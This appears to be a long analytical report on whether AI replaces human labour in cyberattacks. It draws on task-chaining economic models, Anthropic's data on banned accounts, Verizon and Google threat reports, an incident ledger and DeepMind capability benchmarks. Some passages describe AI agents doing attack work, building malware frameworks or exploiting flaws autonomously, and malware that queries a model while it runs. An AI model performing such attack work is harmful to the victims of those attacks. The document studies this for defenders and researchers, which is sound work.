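| A person does all three steps | 26.0 |
| AI does all three, with a check after each | 15.6 |
| AI does the first and last, with a check after each; a person does the middle one | 14.9 |
| AI does all three, with one check at the end | 8.2 |
| AI does the first and last and a script does the middle one, with one check at the end | 5.0 |

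Choosing the fastest option for each step separately leads to the 14.9-minute arrangement. Giving AI the middle step as well reduces the total to 4/(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 8.2 minutes, even though a person is faster at that step alone, because keeping the person there would split the sequence in two and require a second check. AI would only have to get the middle step right about one time in three for the single sequence to be faster. At that rate, the middle step alone would take AI about 12 minutes, twice as long as by hand.

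In the last row, a script that works 99 per cent of the time replaces the AI in the middle, and the total falls to 4/(0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 5.0 minutes. So the script stays, but the person who used to join the steps together loses that work. Checking only whether AI had replaced the conventional tool would miss this displacement.

Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which AI succeeds at the middle step only 30 per cent of the time. Having the AI do the steps as a single sequence still takes 15.6 units of time, against 35.4 when each step goes to whichever of the person or the AI takes less time on it. Most of the saving comes from the first step, which is slow both to do by hand and to check separately. The AI is given the middle step mainly because this connects the first step to the last.

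These results depend on the generous assumptions that running the AI is free, checks are perfect and a failure requires only a rerun. The invented example also assumes that people make no mistakes. Computing costs can reverse the result. At a wage of $30 an hour, the 6.7 minutes saved by using AI for the middle step are worth about $3.33. But each finished job then needs about four more AI attempts at individual steps, so the saving disappears if an attempt costs more than about 84 cents.

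Checking can also become the bottleneck. In the last arrangement, people only instruct the AI and check its work, which would take four minutes even if the AI were perfect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this problem with separate cost curves for doing work and verifying it. A long sequence may be harder to check than a single step. Demirer and colleagues note that their result still holds if checking takes longer, provided that the extra checking costs less than doing the added step separately.

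### Why the order of steps matters

If AI steps can share a check only when they are adjacent, the order of a job's steps can affect how much AI it uses. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a job that has two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes to check, and AI gets it right 70 per cent of the time. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand or 3.5 minutes to check, and AI gets it right 30 per cent of the time. When easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. When the easy steps are side by side, AI does both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

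Their fragmentation index measures how scattered the steps suited to AI are. It is the expected cost of a simple plan for someone who could foresee which steps the AI would get right first time. That person would put each unbroken run of successes into one sequence and handle every other step separately. If every check takes one unit of time and no step is quicker than that by hand, the index is

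FI = Σ(1 − qᵢ) × min(mᵢ, 1/qᵢ) + Σqᵢ − Σqᵢ₋₁qᵢ

where mᵢ is the time a person needs for step i. Only the last sum depends on the order. It adds up the products of neighbouring success rates, so the index is lowest when reliable steps are together. With success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 in that order, the sum is 1.17. If the same steps alternate, it is 0.81, and the index is higher by 0.36 of a check. Demirer and colleagues prove that under these conditions the index always lies between a quarter of the cost of the best possible plan and one and a quarter times that cost. That makes it a rough guide, but one that needs no search through every possible arrangement.

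### Sudden reorganisation

Better AI reduces costs unevenly. Demirer and colleagues model a job with one easy step and one hard step, and vary α, a general measure of AI quality, up to 1. AI gets the easy step right with probability α and the hard step right with probability α¹¹. Below α = 0.5, the cheapest plan uses no AI, so improving the AI saves nothing. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the cheapest plan has AI do the easy step with a check. Above about 0.92, it has AI do both steps with a single check.

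The best arrangement changes at the upper threshold, although AI's ability does not jump there and it still gets the hard step right only about 40 per cent of the time. Just above the threshold, a small gain in quality saves nearly 30 times as much human time as the same gain just below it, because the improvement now affects both steps. Similarly, people could keep doing one stage of an attack through several generations of better models, and then AI could take it over quickly, perhaps because it had improved at a neighbouring stage.

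Over a longer period, firms can also redraw jobs. In Demirer and colleagues' long-run model, a worker's wage reflects every skill the job requires, even while the worker uses only one. Splitting the job between specialists saves on wages, but each hand-off takes time. AI reduces the skill a job needs, which makes broad jobs cheaper, but it can also make hand-offs quicker, which favours narrow jobs. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict which effect will be larger. Criminals who buy access to a company from a specialist face a similar choice, but they also may not trust the seller. AI might let one person do the whole job, or it might make buying from specialists easier.

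### Three tests on ordinary business work

Demirer and colleagues studied ordinary business work. None of their data concern cyberattacks.

One dataset was O\*NET, a US catalogue that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Earlier studies had rated whether access to a language model could at least halve the time for each task, and had recorded which tasks people used Anthropic's Claude chatbot for. O\*NET does not put the tasks in order, so Demirer and colleagues had a language model do it. The other was the Process Classification Framework, a catalogue of 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, in an order documented by practitioners. It had no AI ratings, so the researchers gave each step the ratings of the most similar O\*NET task. This matching loses information. AI did 13 per cent of the tasks in the O\*NET data, but only 4 per cent of the matched business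 process steps.

The first test was whether AI steps cluster. An average run of AI steps was 1.45 steps long in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than in 1,000 random shuffles of the data. AI steps therefore do cluster, but only slightly. An average of 1.45 means that more than half of the runs were a single step, so there was little of the long unsupervised work that the model allows. The usage data come from a study published in 2025, so they don't show how far runs have lengthened since.

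The second test compared similar tasks in different occupations. AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task immediately before or after it. When Demirer and colleagues compared only tasks within the same family of occupations or of the same detailed type, the difference fell to between 4 and 6 points. In these narrower comparisons, whether AI did a task two places away made no clear difference. The business processes had too few comparable steps for this test.

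The third tested whether workflows use less AI when the steps suited to it are scattered. In the business processes, an increase of one standard deviation in scattering went with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done by AI, after controlling for how many steps AI could help with. In O\*NET, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The current evidence is therefore narrower than in the abstract of an earlier version, where Demirer and colleagues reported that scattering reduced AI use "at the job level". They suggest that the effect appears where people recorded the order of the steps, rather than where a language model inferred it. This is plausible, but the business data also have the weaker AI ratings.

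Demirer and colleagues present all three results as associations, not causal effects. Neighbouring tasks often resemble each other, so AI may do both simply because it is good at that kind of work. The second test reduces this problem by comparing similar tasks, but an experiment that changed the order of the steps would be better evidence.

### Reliability over a whole sequence

The model multiplies success rates, which is correct only if failures at different steps are independent. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) helps show how far this holds. In the study, three language models reviewed 300 invented company projects, each of which had to pass a series of checkpoints such as legal, security and procurement. The last column of the table shows the success rate at one checkpoint compounded over an average route of about 5.7 checkpoints.

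| Reviewer | Success at one checkpoint | Success on a whole route | Whole route if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 77% | about 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 42% | about 35% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74% | 25% | about 18% |

The success rate was much lower for whole routes than for single steps, though not as low as multiplying the single-step rates would predict. Failures probably clustered in the same projects, although differences in route length could also explain some of the gap. Clustering makes a sequence more likely to succeed the first time, but it makes reruns less useful because the model may well fail again for the same reason. With clustering, the three-step example would take longer than 8.2 minutes on average, and some jobs would never finish without a person.

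A conventional program with fixed rules passed all 1,700 checkpoints, but Canale supplied both the rules and the facts in a form the program could read. When the information is already organized, as in this benchmark, there is little reason to replace a script with a model.

Canale also shows why handling most cases automatically may save less work than it seems. If people still handle 20 per cent of the cases, and these take twice as long as average, people still do 40 per cent of the work. If automation also makes those cases take 50 per cent longer, they take up 60 per cent of the original hours. A model that handles the easy four-fifths of an attacker's cases could therefore leave people with most of the work.

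### How far the model applies to attacks

The least realistic assumption for cyberattacks is that a failed step can simply be rerun. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that AI suits problems it can solve offline before using the solution. Automation may be harder when the model has to search for a solution in the real environment, where some actions permanently end the search. Heelan says several tasks in an intrusion are like this, including getting in by exploiting a flaw.

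If the first mistake ends the three-step job, using AI for every step succeeds 49 per cent of the time. Having a person do the middle step raises the success rate to 81 per cent, and using the script for that step raises it to 80 per cent. An attacker with thousands of interchangeable targets can move on to the next one after a failure, and can still prefer the cheaper option of using AI throughout. Someone who needs to get into one particular network may prefer to pay for the person, or better still the script. The case for long AI-run sequences is therefore strongest for the attacks that Herley calls scalable.

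Even mistakes that do not end the attack can change which option is better. The all-AI sequence fails about 1.06 times per finished job, compared with 0.22 times with a person in the middle and about 0.25 with the script there. If each failure adds more than about eight minutes on top of the rerun, the person again becomes a better choice than the AI. In practice, a failure inside a sequence may also do more damage than one a person catches immediately, because later steps will already have acted on the mistake.

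Rerunning a failed attack also carries a risk that rerunning an office task doesn't, because defenders can respond. A security team that notices a failed intrusion may close the route or start watching more closely, and the success rates in the formula would then fall after each attempt. A script's 99 per cent could fall too, since its steps are fixed and the system it was written for has changed. None of the economic models covered here includes an opponent, so judging how much this matters requires evidence from operations that agents have run.

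The final check may be easier in some attacks than in office work. A script can often confirm whether a login works, which would remove even the last human step. Other results are harder to judge. A file may be worthless, or the whole network may be a decoy of the kind tested in *Make the Adversary Spend More*. An unsupervised sequence could continue for a long time without detecting this, and a human check at the end would come after the effort had been wasted.

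Attackers also have more ways round a weak step than Kremer's model allows. If one way into a network fails, there may be another, and a few people still fall for a clumsy phishing email. The O-ring model fits best when every stage is essential and can be completed in only one way. Even where it fits only loosely, counting the stages that AI can help with is a poor way to forecast displacement, because AI could assist with half the steps in an attack and save little labour if a person still had to connect them. To measure displacement, an investigator would need a record of who or what performed each step in a single operation, and where a person had to intervene.

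## What threat reports show attackers asking AI to do

Companies that run commercial AI models have records of what attackers asked the models to do, though these records cover only part of an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses such records to study 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

### How Anthropic built its dataset

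Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned more than 832 accounts for such activity that year, and Guru and colleagues analysed those with enough detail. They summarised each user's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

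Each of the 13,873 observations seems to represent one account using AI for one technique, since the 832 accounts average 16.7 observations each, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account. If so, the data can show how many attackers used AI for a task, but not how much work it saved them.

Most of the accounts wanted help with software:

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
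|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Interfering with security software | about 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in the same network) | 6.5% |

The same row can cover very different kinds of help. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches by the US telecoms company Verizon, includes an analysis of 11 months of Anthropic's data, covering 793 accounts. According to Verizon, some people had the model write code for a technique, and others had it carry out the technique as an agent. Someone in the "collecting data" row may therefore have had AI do an operator's work, collecting data inside a company's network, or a programmer's work, writing a script that would collect data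 later.

Guru and colleagues report that 80 per cent of the accounts misused Claude Code, an agentic coding tool. A person can use it to write a program or to direct an operation, so knowing that attackers used it does not settle which they did.

### Two ways to count lateral movement

Fifty-four of the 832 accounts (6.5 per cent) used AI for lateral movement, which made up about 97 of the 13,873 observations (0.7 per cent). The percentages differ because the first is a share of accounts and the second a share of observations. An account that used AI for 20 techniques, two of them for lateral movement, counts as one of the 54 accounts but adds only two lateral movement observations to the total.

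The share of accounts is a better guide to how many attackers wanted this help than the share of observations, because the share of observations also depends on how finely MITRE divides its categories. Guru and colleagues count 64 techniques under the tactic Defense Evasion, so one attacker could generate many observations there. Defense Evasion was the largest tactic in the data, and 84.4 per cent of the accounts used AI for it.

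Measuring displacement would require dividing by the number of attackers who did any lateral movement, with or without AI. The 54 would be about two-thirds of that group if it numbered 80, but less than 8 per cent if it numbered 700. The group could be much smaller than 832, because many of the 832 may never have broken into a network.

Lateral movement (spreading between machines in a network), privilege escalation (gaining more powerful access), exfiltration (copying data out) and impact (such as destroying data) together accounted for only 8.7 per cent of observations. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers used AI more for preparation than for decisions inside a live network. Attackers may prefer this because a program that fails on their own computer alerts nobody, while a failure inside the network can alert defenders. But the same pattern would appear if most of the attackers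 never reached these later stages.

### The risk score and the change between half-years

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100 by adding three parts:

Risk = T + V + I

The threat score (T) is worth up to 35 points and covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Claude itself graded the skill. The vulnerability score (V) is also worth up to 35 and covers how far the model could enable the harm, with extra weight for products that can automate actions. The impact score (I) is worth up to 30 and covers actual or potential consequences.

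Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so an account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact would score zero. Anthropic's method adds them, which gives that account 60. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get attention. They point out that the score therefore does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also does not measure how much labour AI saves.

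The share of accounts with a score of medium or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Most of these were probably medium, because fewer than 1 per cent of accounts rated high or critical in the slightly smaller dataset that Verizon analysed. Over the same period, use of AI to identify user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9 per cent, and use for automated exfiltration rose by 6.2 per cent. Use for developing capabilities fell by 12 per cent, and use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent.

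Guru and colleagues interpret this as a move towards work inside victims' networks, although they call the change in tasks "subtle" and found that the most common techniques stayed much the same. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the higher risk scores.

Uneven detection could greatly distort how common each kind of request appears. In an invented example, 500 people ask for help with malware and 500 ask for help inside a network. The provider catches 40 per cent of the malware group but only 10 per cent of the network group, so it bans 200 malware accounts and 50 network accounts. Network help then makes up 20 per cent of bans, although half the people asked for it. If the provider starts catching 20 per cent of the network group, that share rises to a third, even though attackers have not changed their behaviour.

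The scoring method also affects one of the main findings. Accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, which made lateral movement the strongest marker of high risk of any technique. But the score includes points for impact, and someone working inside a victim's network will tend to get more of them. Guru and colleagues found that removing their measure of skill from the score barely changed the ranking of accounts, but that check does not address the impact points.

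Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes this small difference to AI now performing technical tasks for people who lack the skill. This may be right, but the data include no comparison group of attackers without AI. A beginner who buys a ready-made piece of malware also gets many techniques at once, so a wide range of techniques was a poor sign of skill even before AI. A count of techniques also doesn't show how an attacker combined them. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

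### Most AI-written malware had many predecessors

Of the 832 accounts, 560 asked for help with malware, the most common request. Attackers already had plenty of malware before AI, so these requests are the best test in these data of whether AI displaces conventional tools.

For each observation of an attacker using AI for a technique, Verizon's researchers counted the programs in MITRE's catalogue that already used that technique. They reasoned that a technique that few programs used was probably rare in real attacks. Across 9,897 observations, the median count was 55 programs. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none.

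Verizon concludes that AI was mainly automating and scaling techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. Its researchers warn that this finding could be out of date by publication, and the data end in February 2026.

The median of 55 describes what attackers typically asked for. Each request counts separately, so popular techniques dominate the median. A list that counted each technique once would probably contain a larger share of rare ones. The measure also cannot detect techniques missing from the catalogue, because Anthropic had to fit every observation into an existing category. Verizon makes this limit clear and uses "rare" to mean uncommon within ATT&CK.

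Two programs that use the same technique also may not be interchangeable, because they may run on different systems or one may be much less reliable. The figure of 55 therefore shows that attackers were asking for familiar functions, but not whether they could have got the same result from an existing program.

### Duplicating old tools or replacing the work behind them

One reading is that AI duplicates existing tools. Someone who could have downloaded a program instead has a model write one, and the attack goes ahead much as before. This reading fits the suggestion by Verizon's researchers that many users were handing basic tasks to AI, and the low demand for AI coding tools that Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums. Some of the accounts may also belong to beginners whose malware never reached a victim.

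Alternatively, **AI may replace the work of buying, adapting and maintaining tools**. Attackers cannot always get a program listed in ATT&CK, because some malware belongs to a single group and some costs money. Even a free program may not suit the attacker's purpose, and defenders have often already studied the listed programs. An attacker may therefore need somebody to alter an old program even though 55 others do roughly the same thing.

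Suppose a malicious program stops working after 100 uses because defenders have learned to recognise it. Updating it takes a programmer ten hours at $30 an hour, so maintenance costs $3 per use. If AI cuts the work to one hour and costs almost nothing to run, maintenance falls to 30 cents per use. The attacker could keep the savings, or still spend $3 per use and update the program after every ten uses. The program would still be a conventional script using a familiar technique, so Verizon's measure would not change.

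This second reading better explains why so many people ask for things that already exist. Users of about 65 per cent of the accounts wanted help disguising files or code, which suggests demand for altered versions of familiar software. The evidence is indirect, though, because neither Anthropic nor Verizon has data on whether malware sellers are losing customers or cutting their prices, as they probably would if AI were replacing purchased malware on a large scale.

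Both readings are probably true of different people. A beginner who already has a good free tool gains little from a new one, but a seller who maintains malware for hundreds of customers could use AI to save many hours of programming. The seller might pass some of the benefit on to customers through lower prices or more frequent updates. AI would then replace programmers, and conventional malware would become more common.

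Evidence from outside the AI companies also suggests that attackers mainly use AI to create material for their attacks. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the security company CrowdStrike found in its 2026 threat-hunting report that attackers most often used AI to produce resources such as payloads (the code that does the damage) or commands. Some of the commands were for use after the attacker gained access, so this category includes some work inside networks as well as preparation.

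### VoidLink and malware that calls a model

VoidLink is a malware framework, a base on which attackers can build and run several tools. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that Verizon ends its timeline of the year with the discovery of VoidLink in December, and that an AI agent wrote the framework in six days. Verizon calls this "a point of no return for automated threat development".

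Six days is a very short elapsed time for a whole framework, but the labour saved depends on how much a person did during those days and what that person would have done without AI. Suppose somebody supervised the agent for eight hours a day, or 48 hours in all. If a programmer would otherwise have needed three months of full-time work, about 520 hours, the agent saved roughly 90 per cent of the labour. If the attacker could have used an existing framework that worked equally well, they spent 48 hours on the project and saved no labour.

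VoidLink is still stronger evidence of displacement than a request for help with a small script, because large software takes programmers a long time to write, and a person who can write it in a week no longer needs to recruit a team. It also fits the earlier calculation, in which AI lowers the cost of building a script.

Another kind of malware uses an AI model while it runs. In November 2025, Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to request new code from Google's Gemini model at intervals, so that the model would do updating work normally done by a programmer. Google said the program could not yet compromise a victim's network or device, and disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

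Extra copies of malware are no longer almost free to run when each one calls a model. If 100,000 copies each make one request a day at a cent per request, the attacker pays $1,000 a day. Asking the model once and sending the answer to every copy would cost a cent, plus the cost of distribution. Calling a model from each machine makes sense only if the machines need different answers or if distributing updates is difficult. Doing so also makes the malware depend on a company that can cut off access, as Google did.

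These are early examples, and Google's later reports describe much wider use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that attackers had become more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering (deceiving people into helping an attack) and malware development in the last quarter of 2025. By May, the group was describing a move from early AI-enabled operations to "industrial-scale" use. It drew on misuse of Gemini and on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had investigated, so it could see some attacks from the victim's side.

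### From assistance to attack work

Reports of individual attacks cover a longer period than Anthropic's single year. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public ledger of cyberattacks in which published reports state or credibly suspect that the attacker used AI. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 incidents since January 2023. It classifies each by whether AI assisted a person, worked semi-autonomously or ran on its own, and counts the last two as AI doing "attack work".

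| Year | Incidents | AI assisted a person | AI did attack work | Share with AI doing attack work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 | 45% |

The other five incidents are from 2023. The number of cases in which AI only assisted a person also rose, so there is no sign in the reports that attackers had stopped using AI as an assistant. Of the 92 incidents in which AI carried out attack work, 67 were semi-autonomous and 25 were autonomous.

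The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 2025 share of 16 per cent had already applied in 2024, the probability of finding no such case in 27 independent reports would have been below 1 per cent. However, the reports are not fully independent, because all five entries for February 2024, almost a fifth of that year's total, come from one announcement in which OpenAI and Microsoft exposed state-linked groups.

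The mix of crimes also affects the percentages. Ten of the 27 entries for 2024 involve deepfakes or cloned voices, which con artists used to impersonate someone on a call or in an advertisement. AI creates the imitation, but a person usually runs the fraud. Even without those ten entries, the 2024 figure would be zero out of 17, so a drop in deepfake reports doesn't fully explain the change since then.

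The ledger grades 146 of its 289 incidents as confirmed, usually because an AI company, a victim, a government or the main investigator had direct evidence. Another 110 are graded "strong", meaning that a credible organisation inferred the use of AI from traces such as code style, and 33 are only suspected. Only 57 of the incidents have reports from two or more independent publishers.

Miessler (2026) built the ledger in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* to find out how much attackers really use AI. He says he has certainly missed some incidents and got others wrong. He also indexed 154 open-source "harnesses", programs that let a model carry out hacking tasks as an agent. Published reports link 14 of them to real attacks by 26 groups, and seven of the 14 to confirmed breaches. Attackers can download the software around the model, just as earlier attackers downloaded exploit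 frameworks. But reports link no attack to the other 140 harnesses, so the number of available tools is a poor measure of how many attackers use them.

Google's more recent findings are consistent with the ledger. In the September 2026 edition of its threat tracker, Google described a financially motivated attacker who used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. In November, the Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system, without human input, exploited flaws for which software makers had already issued fixes.

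Six hours is fast for planning, programming and launching an operation, but Google's figure would be better evidence of how much work AI replaced if it came with a comparison. An experienced gang may also be able to launch a campaign in an afternoon, using scripts it mostly wrote months earlier. If so, AI would save the most time for an attacker starting from scratch.

The ledger and Anthropic's study give very different figures for how much AI does inside attacks, but both can be accurate because they measure different things. In 2026, AI did attack work in 45 per cent of the ledger's incidents, whereas only 6.5 per cent of Anthropic's accounts used it for lateral movement. Attack work can include many things besides lateral movement. The ledger also contains attacks that somebody considered worth publishing, while Anthropic's data cover an earlier period and include people who may never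 have attacked anyone.

### Who gets counted and who does the counting

Anthropic's data covers only people who use Claude, so it misses attackers who use another company's model or run a downloadable model on their own machines. Some attackers may divide their work between providers, so that Anthropic sees the malware and another company sees what happens inside the network. Anthropic also now blocks some requests on its most capable models, including requests to develop ransomware, which may lead attackers to take those tasks elsewhere. A fall in such requests to Claude would therefore not necessarily mean that fewer attackers wanted the help.

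The 832 accounts are also the ones that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Explicit requests for malware are probably easier to recognise than routine-looking questions about a computer network, which ordinary administrators also ask. Skilled attackers may be better at hiding their purpose. If so, the data overstate the share of attackers who want malware and understate the share who want help later in an attack, though nobody knows by how much.

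Publicity has a similar effect on the ledger. Journalists and security companies have become much more interested in AI, and an attack that AI ran alone is more newsworthy than one in which it only corrected grammar. This could raise both the number of reported incidents and the share in which AI does attack work. It is unlikely to explain the whole rise from zero to 45 per cent, because that would require many unreported AI-run attacks in 2024, when models were much less capable as agents.

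As AI use becomes normal, investigators may also stop mentioning it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, who thinks it is safe to assume that every attacker now uses AI in some way. If he is right, a growing count of "AI-enabled" attacks will eventually be no more informative than a count of attacks that involved a search engine.

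Most of the organisations behind these reports have a commercial interest in the subject. Google, Verizon and CrowdStrike sell security services, and concern about AI attacks can help to sell them. Anthropic has conflicting interests, because a report on misuse shows that its investigators are vigilant but also that its product is useful to criminals. Verizon found that most of the techniques were familiar and advised defenders that they did not need to reinvent their defences. This finding is somewhat more credible because it went against Verizon's commercial interest.

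The reports also overlap. Verizon's malware figures come from Anthropic's data on the same accounts, so they don't independently confirm Anthropic's findings. The ledger collects cases that AI companies and security firms have already published. Agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it looks. The CrowdStrike finding is useful partly because it draws on different evidence, since the company watches for intruders in its customers' systems.

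Even a complete log of requests would not show whether the attacks succeeded. For example, phishing made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but Verizon found that phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16 per cent. A log also cannot show what the attacker would have done without the model.

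## What expert assessments and capability benchmarks measure

AI companies' records show what attackers asked a model to do, but not whether it could do the work. Researchers have studied this by asking experts to judge each stage of an attack, and by giving models tasks and scoring the results. Neither method measures displacement unless researchers also assess how well a script would have done the same work.

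### Two early assessments

Mirsky and colleagues published the first version of their survey in July 2021, before language models came into wide use. According to Happe and Cito, Mirsky's team reviewed the research literature, questioned experts from universities, industry and government, and listed 33 ways AI could help attackers. The team concluded that AI mainly affected the early stages of an attack, because no AI system was mature enough to carry on without human supervision. They did not expect botnets to be able to navigate a company's network on their own in the near future. By early 2025, however, researchers had built prototypes that used language models to attack whole test networks.

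A list of possible uses does not show whether AI would do any of them better than existing software. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, came closer to showing this by splitting an attack into five phases and examining whether AI made skilled attackers more capable or allowed less skilled people to take part.

| Phase | What DFRLab expected from AI in 2024 | What attackers already had |
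|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Faster research from public sources, mostly for attackers with few resources | Scanners, which experienced attackers would usually find easier than new AI-written code |
| Gaining access | More phishing, and better phishing by beginners; little help with finding new flaws | Skilled writers, whose emails did better in two studies; tools for finding flaws |
| Moving through a network | Slight help for beginners with simple commands | Established tools, with no evidence that AI-written code was better |
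| Impact | Modest help with writing ransomware | Ransomware for sale |
| Avoiding detection | Faster programming for people who already knew what they wanted | Their own expertise |

DFRLab based its judgement about finding flaws partly on a 2021 test of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The testers found no case where Codex did better than even basic programs that check source code for faults. That result is long out of date, but comparing AI with a conventional tool was the right way to study whether AI displaces such tools.

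DFRLab also ran an experiment in June 2023 in which four people, three of whom had never written code, played online hacking games with help from either ChatGPT or Google Search. ChatGPT helped them write simple commands much faster, but it was less useful for open-ended problems, and one participant spent more than an hour following a wrong answer. Four people are too few to measure the size of the benefit, and comparing ChatGPT with a search engine could not show whether AI was better than a ready-made hacking tool.

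DFRLab's assessment already took into account the consequences of failure, D in the earlier formula. In a separate study, an agent built on GPT-4 completed 42 per cent of command-line tasks. DFRLab thought this success rate might be good enough for reconnaissance, where failures have minor consequences, but not for a whole attack.

### How Google DeepMind priced the stages

For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Google DeepMind researchers chose seven typical attack chains from 12,000 recorded attempts to misuse AI and a separate dataset of cyber incidents. The chains include phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a website with traffic) and attacks through previously unknown flaws. The researchers compare this collection to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Estimating the cost of the same attacks again as models improve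 would show which were becoming cheaper.

To find the expensive stages, ten of Google's offensive security experts then studied 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the WannaCry ransomware worm. They estimated how many days and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers valued the labour at a salary of $500,000 and called any stage that took at least 10 per cent of the total cost a bottleneck.

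| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

Installation and command and control probably cost little because software already automates most of the work. Weaponization costs a lot because somebody has to build that software. In the task-based model, much of the weaponization cost would be F, the cost of building a script, rather than c, the cost of running it.

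The survey's estimates approximate the cheapest way to do each stage with people and conventional tools, assuming that the experts allowed for ordinary security software. AI has an advantage at a stage if it can do the work for less. If a stage accounts for a share s of the total cost and AI cuts the cost of that stage by a fraction r, the whole attack becomes cheaper by

s × r

Halving the cost of weaponization would therefore make an average attack about 18 per cent cheaper. If weaponization were free, the same budget would pay for 1/(1 − 0.359) ≈ 1.56 times as many attacks, as long as the attacker could spend the savings on the other stages. If only installation were free, the budget would pay for only about 3 per cent more attacks.

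These figures do not show whether AI replaces the people who do the work. The cost of weaponization could fall by the same amount whether a model replaces a programmer or helps the programmer write more scripts.

A stage's share of the cost also doesn't show whether it is a bottleneck in the strict sense, meaning that it limits the whole operation. By DeepMind's looser definition, the 13 attacks had 34 bottlenecks, or about 2.6 each. Even weaponization, at 36 per cent of the cost, may not limit the operation if the attacker can easily hire more programmers.

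The researchers chose exceptionally damaging attacks, several of them by governments, so the shares may be quite different for everyday crime. One case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The seven stages also leave out turning access into money. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, still lists an analysis of attackers' bottlenecks and a structured dataset of past operations among the projects researchers should undertake.

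### DeepMind's tests and results

The next step was to test a model on skills needed at the costly stages. In April 2025, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) announced that DeepMind had created a benchmark of 50 challenges covering the entire attack chain. The paper's abstract also calls the challenges new, but its section on the benchmark explains that DeepMind chose them from the unpublished library of an outside company, Pattern Labs. They were still new to the model, which matters for a fair test.

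Each of the 50 challenges was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, limited to 30 commands per challenge. According to the paper's results section, it solved 11 challenges, including half of the eight easy ones but only one of the 12 hard ones. The introduction instead gives the total solved as 12, with no hard challenges among them.

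| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% |

The researchers suggest that the model did best at avoiding detection because those tasks depended less on long sequences of commands typed without error. On other tasks, it often made small errors or kept trying variations of a plan that had already failed. There were only 50 challenges across four skills, so a few more successes could noticeably change the success rate for a skill.

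In the last step, the researchers used the results to estimate where AI could make attacks cheaper, so that defenders would know which stages to protect first. This takes considerable judgement, because the saving depends on the model's success rate, the cost of each attempt and what the attacker would otherwise have used. A 30 per cent success rate at malware challenges therefore does not mean that malware becomes 30 per cent cheaper. The researchers concluded that the model, which is now several generations old, could not carry out a whole attack or significantly assist a high-impact one.

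### Some stages have many tests and others hardly any

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that they mostly measured how well AI could construct exploits. Such tests are convenient because a computer can mark them automatically by checking whether the exploit works.

Other parts of an attack are harder to test. Flynn and colleagues found that existing evaluations often overlooked how attackers hide and keep their access. The table shows which stages of the attack chain several recent tests cover.

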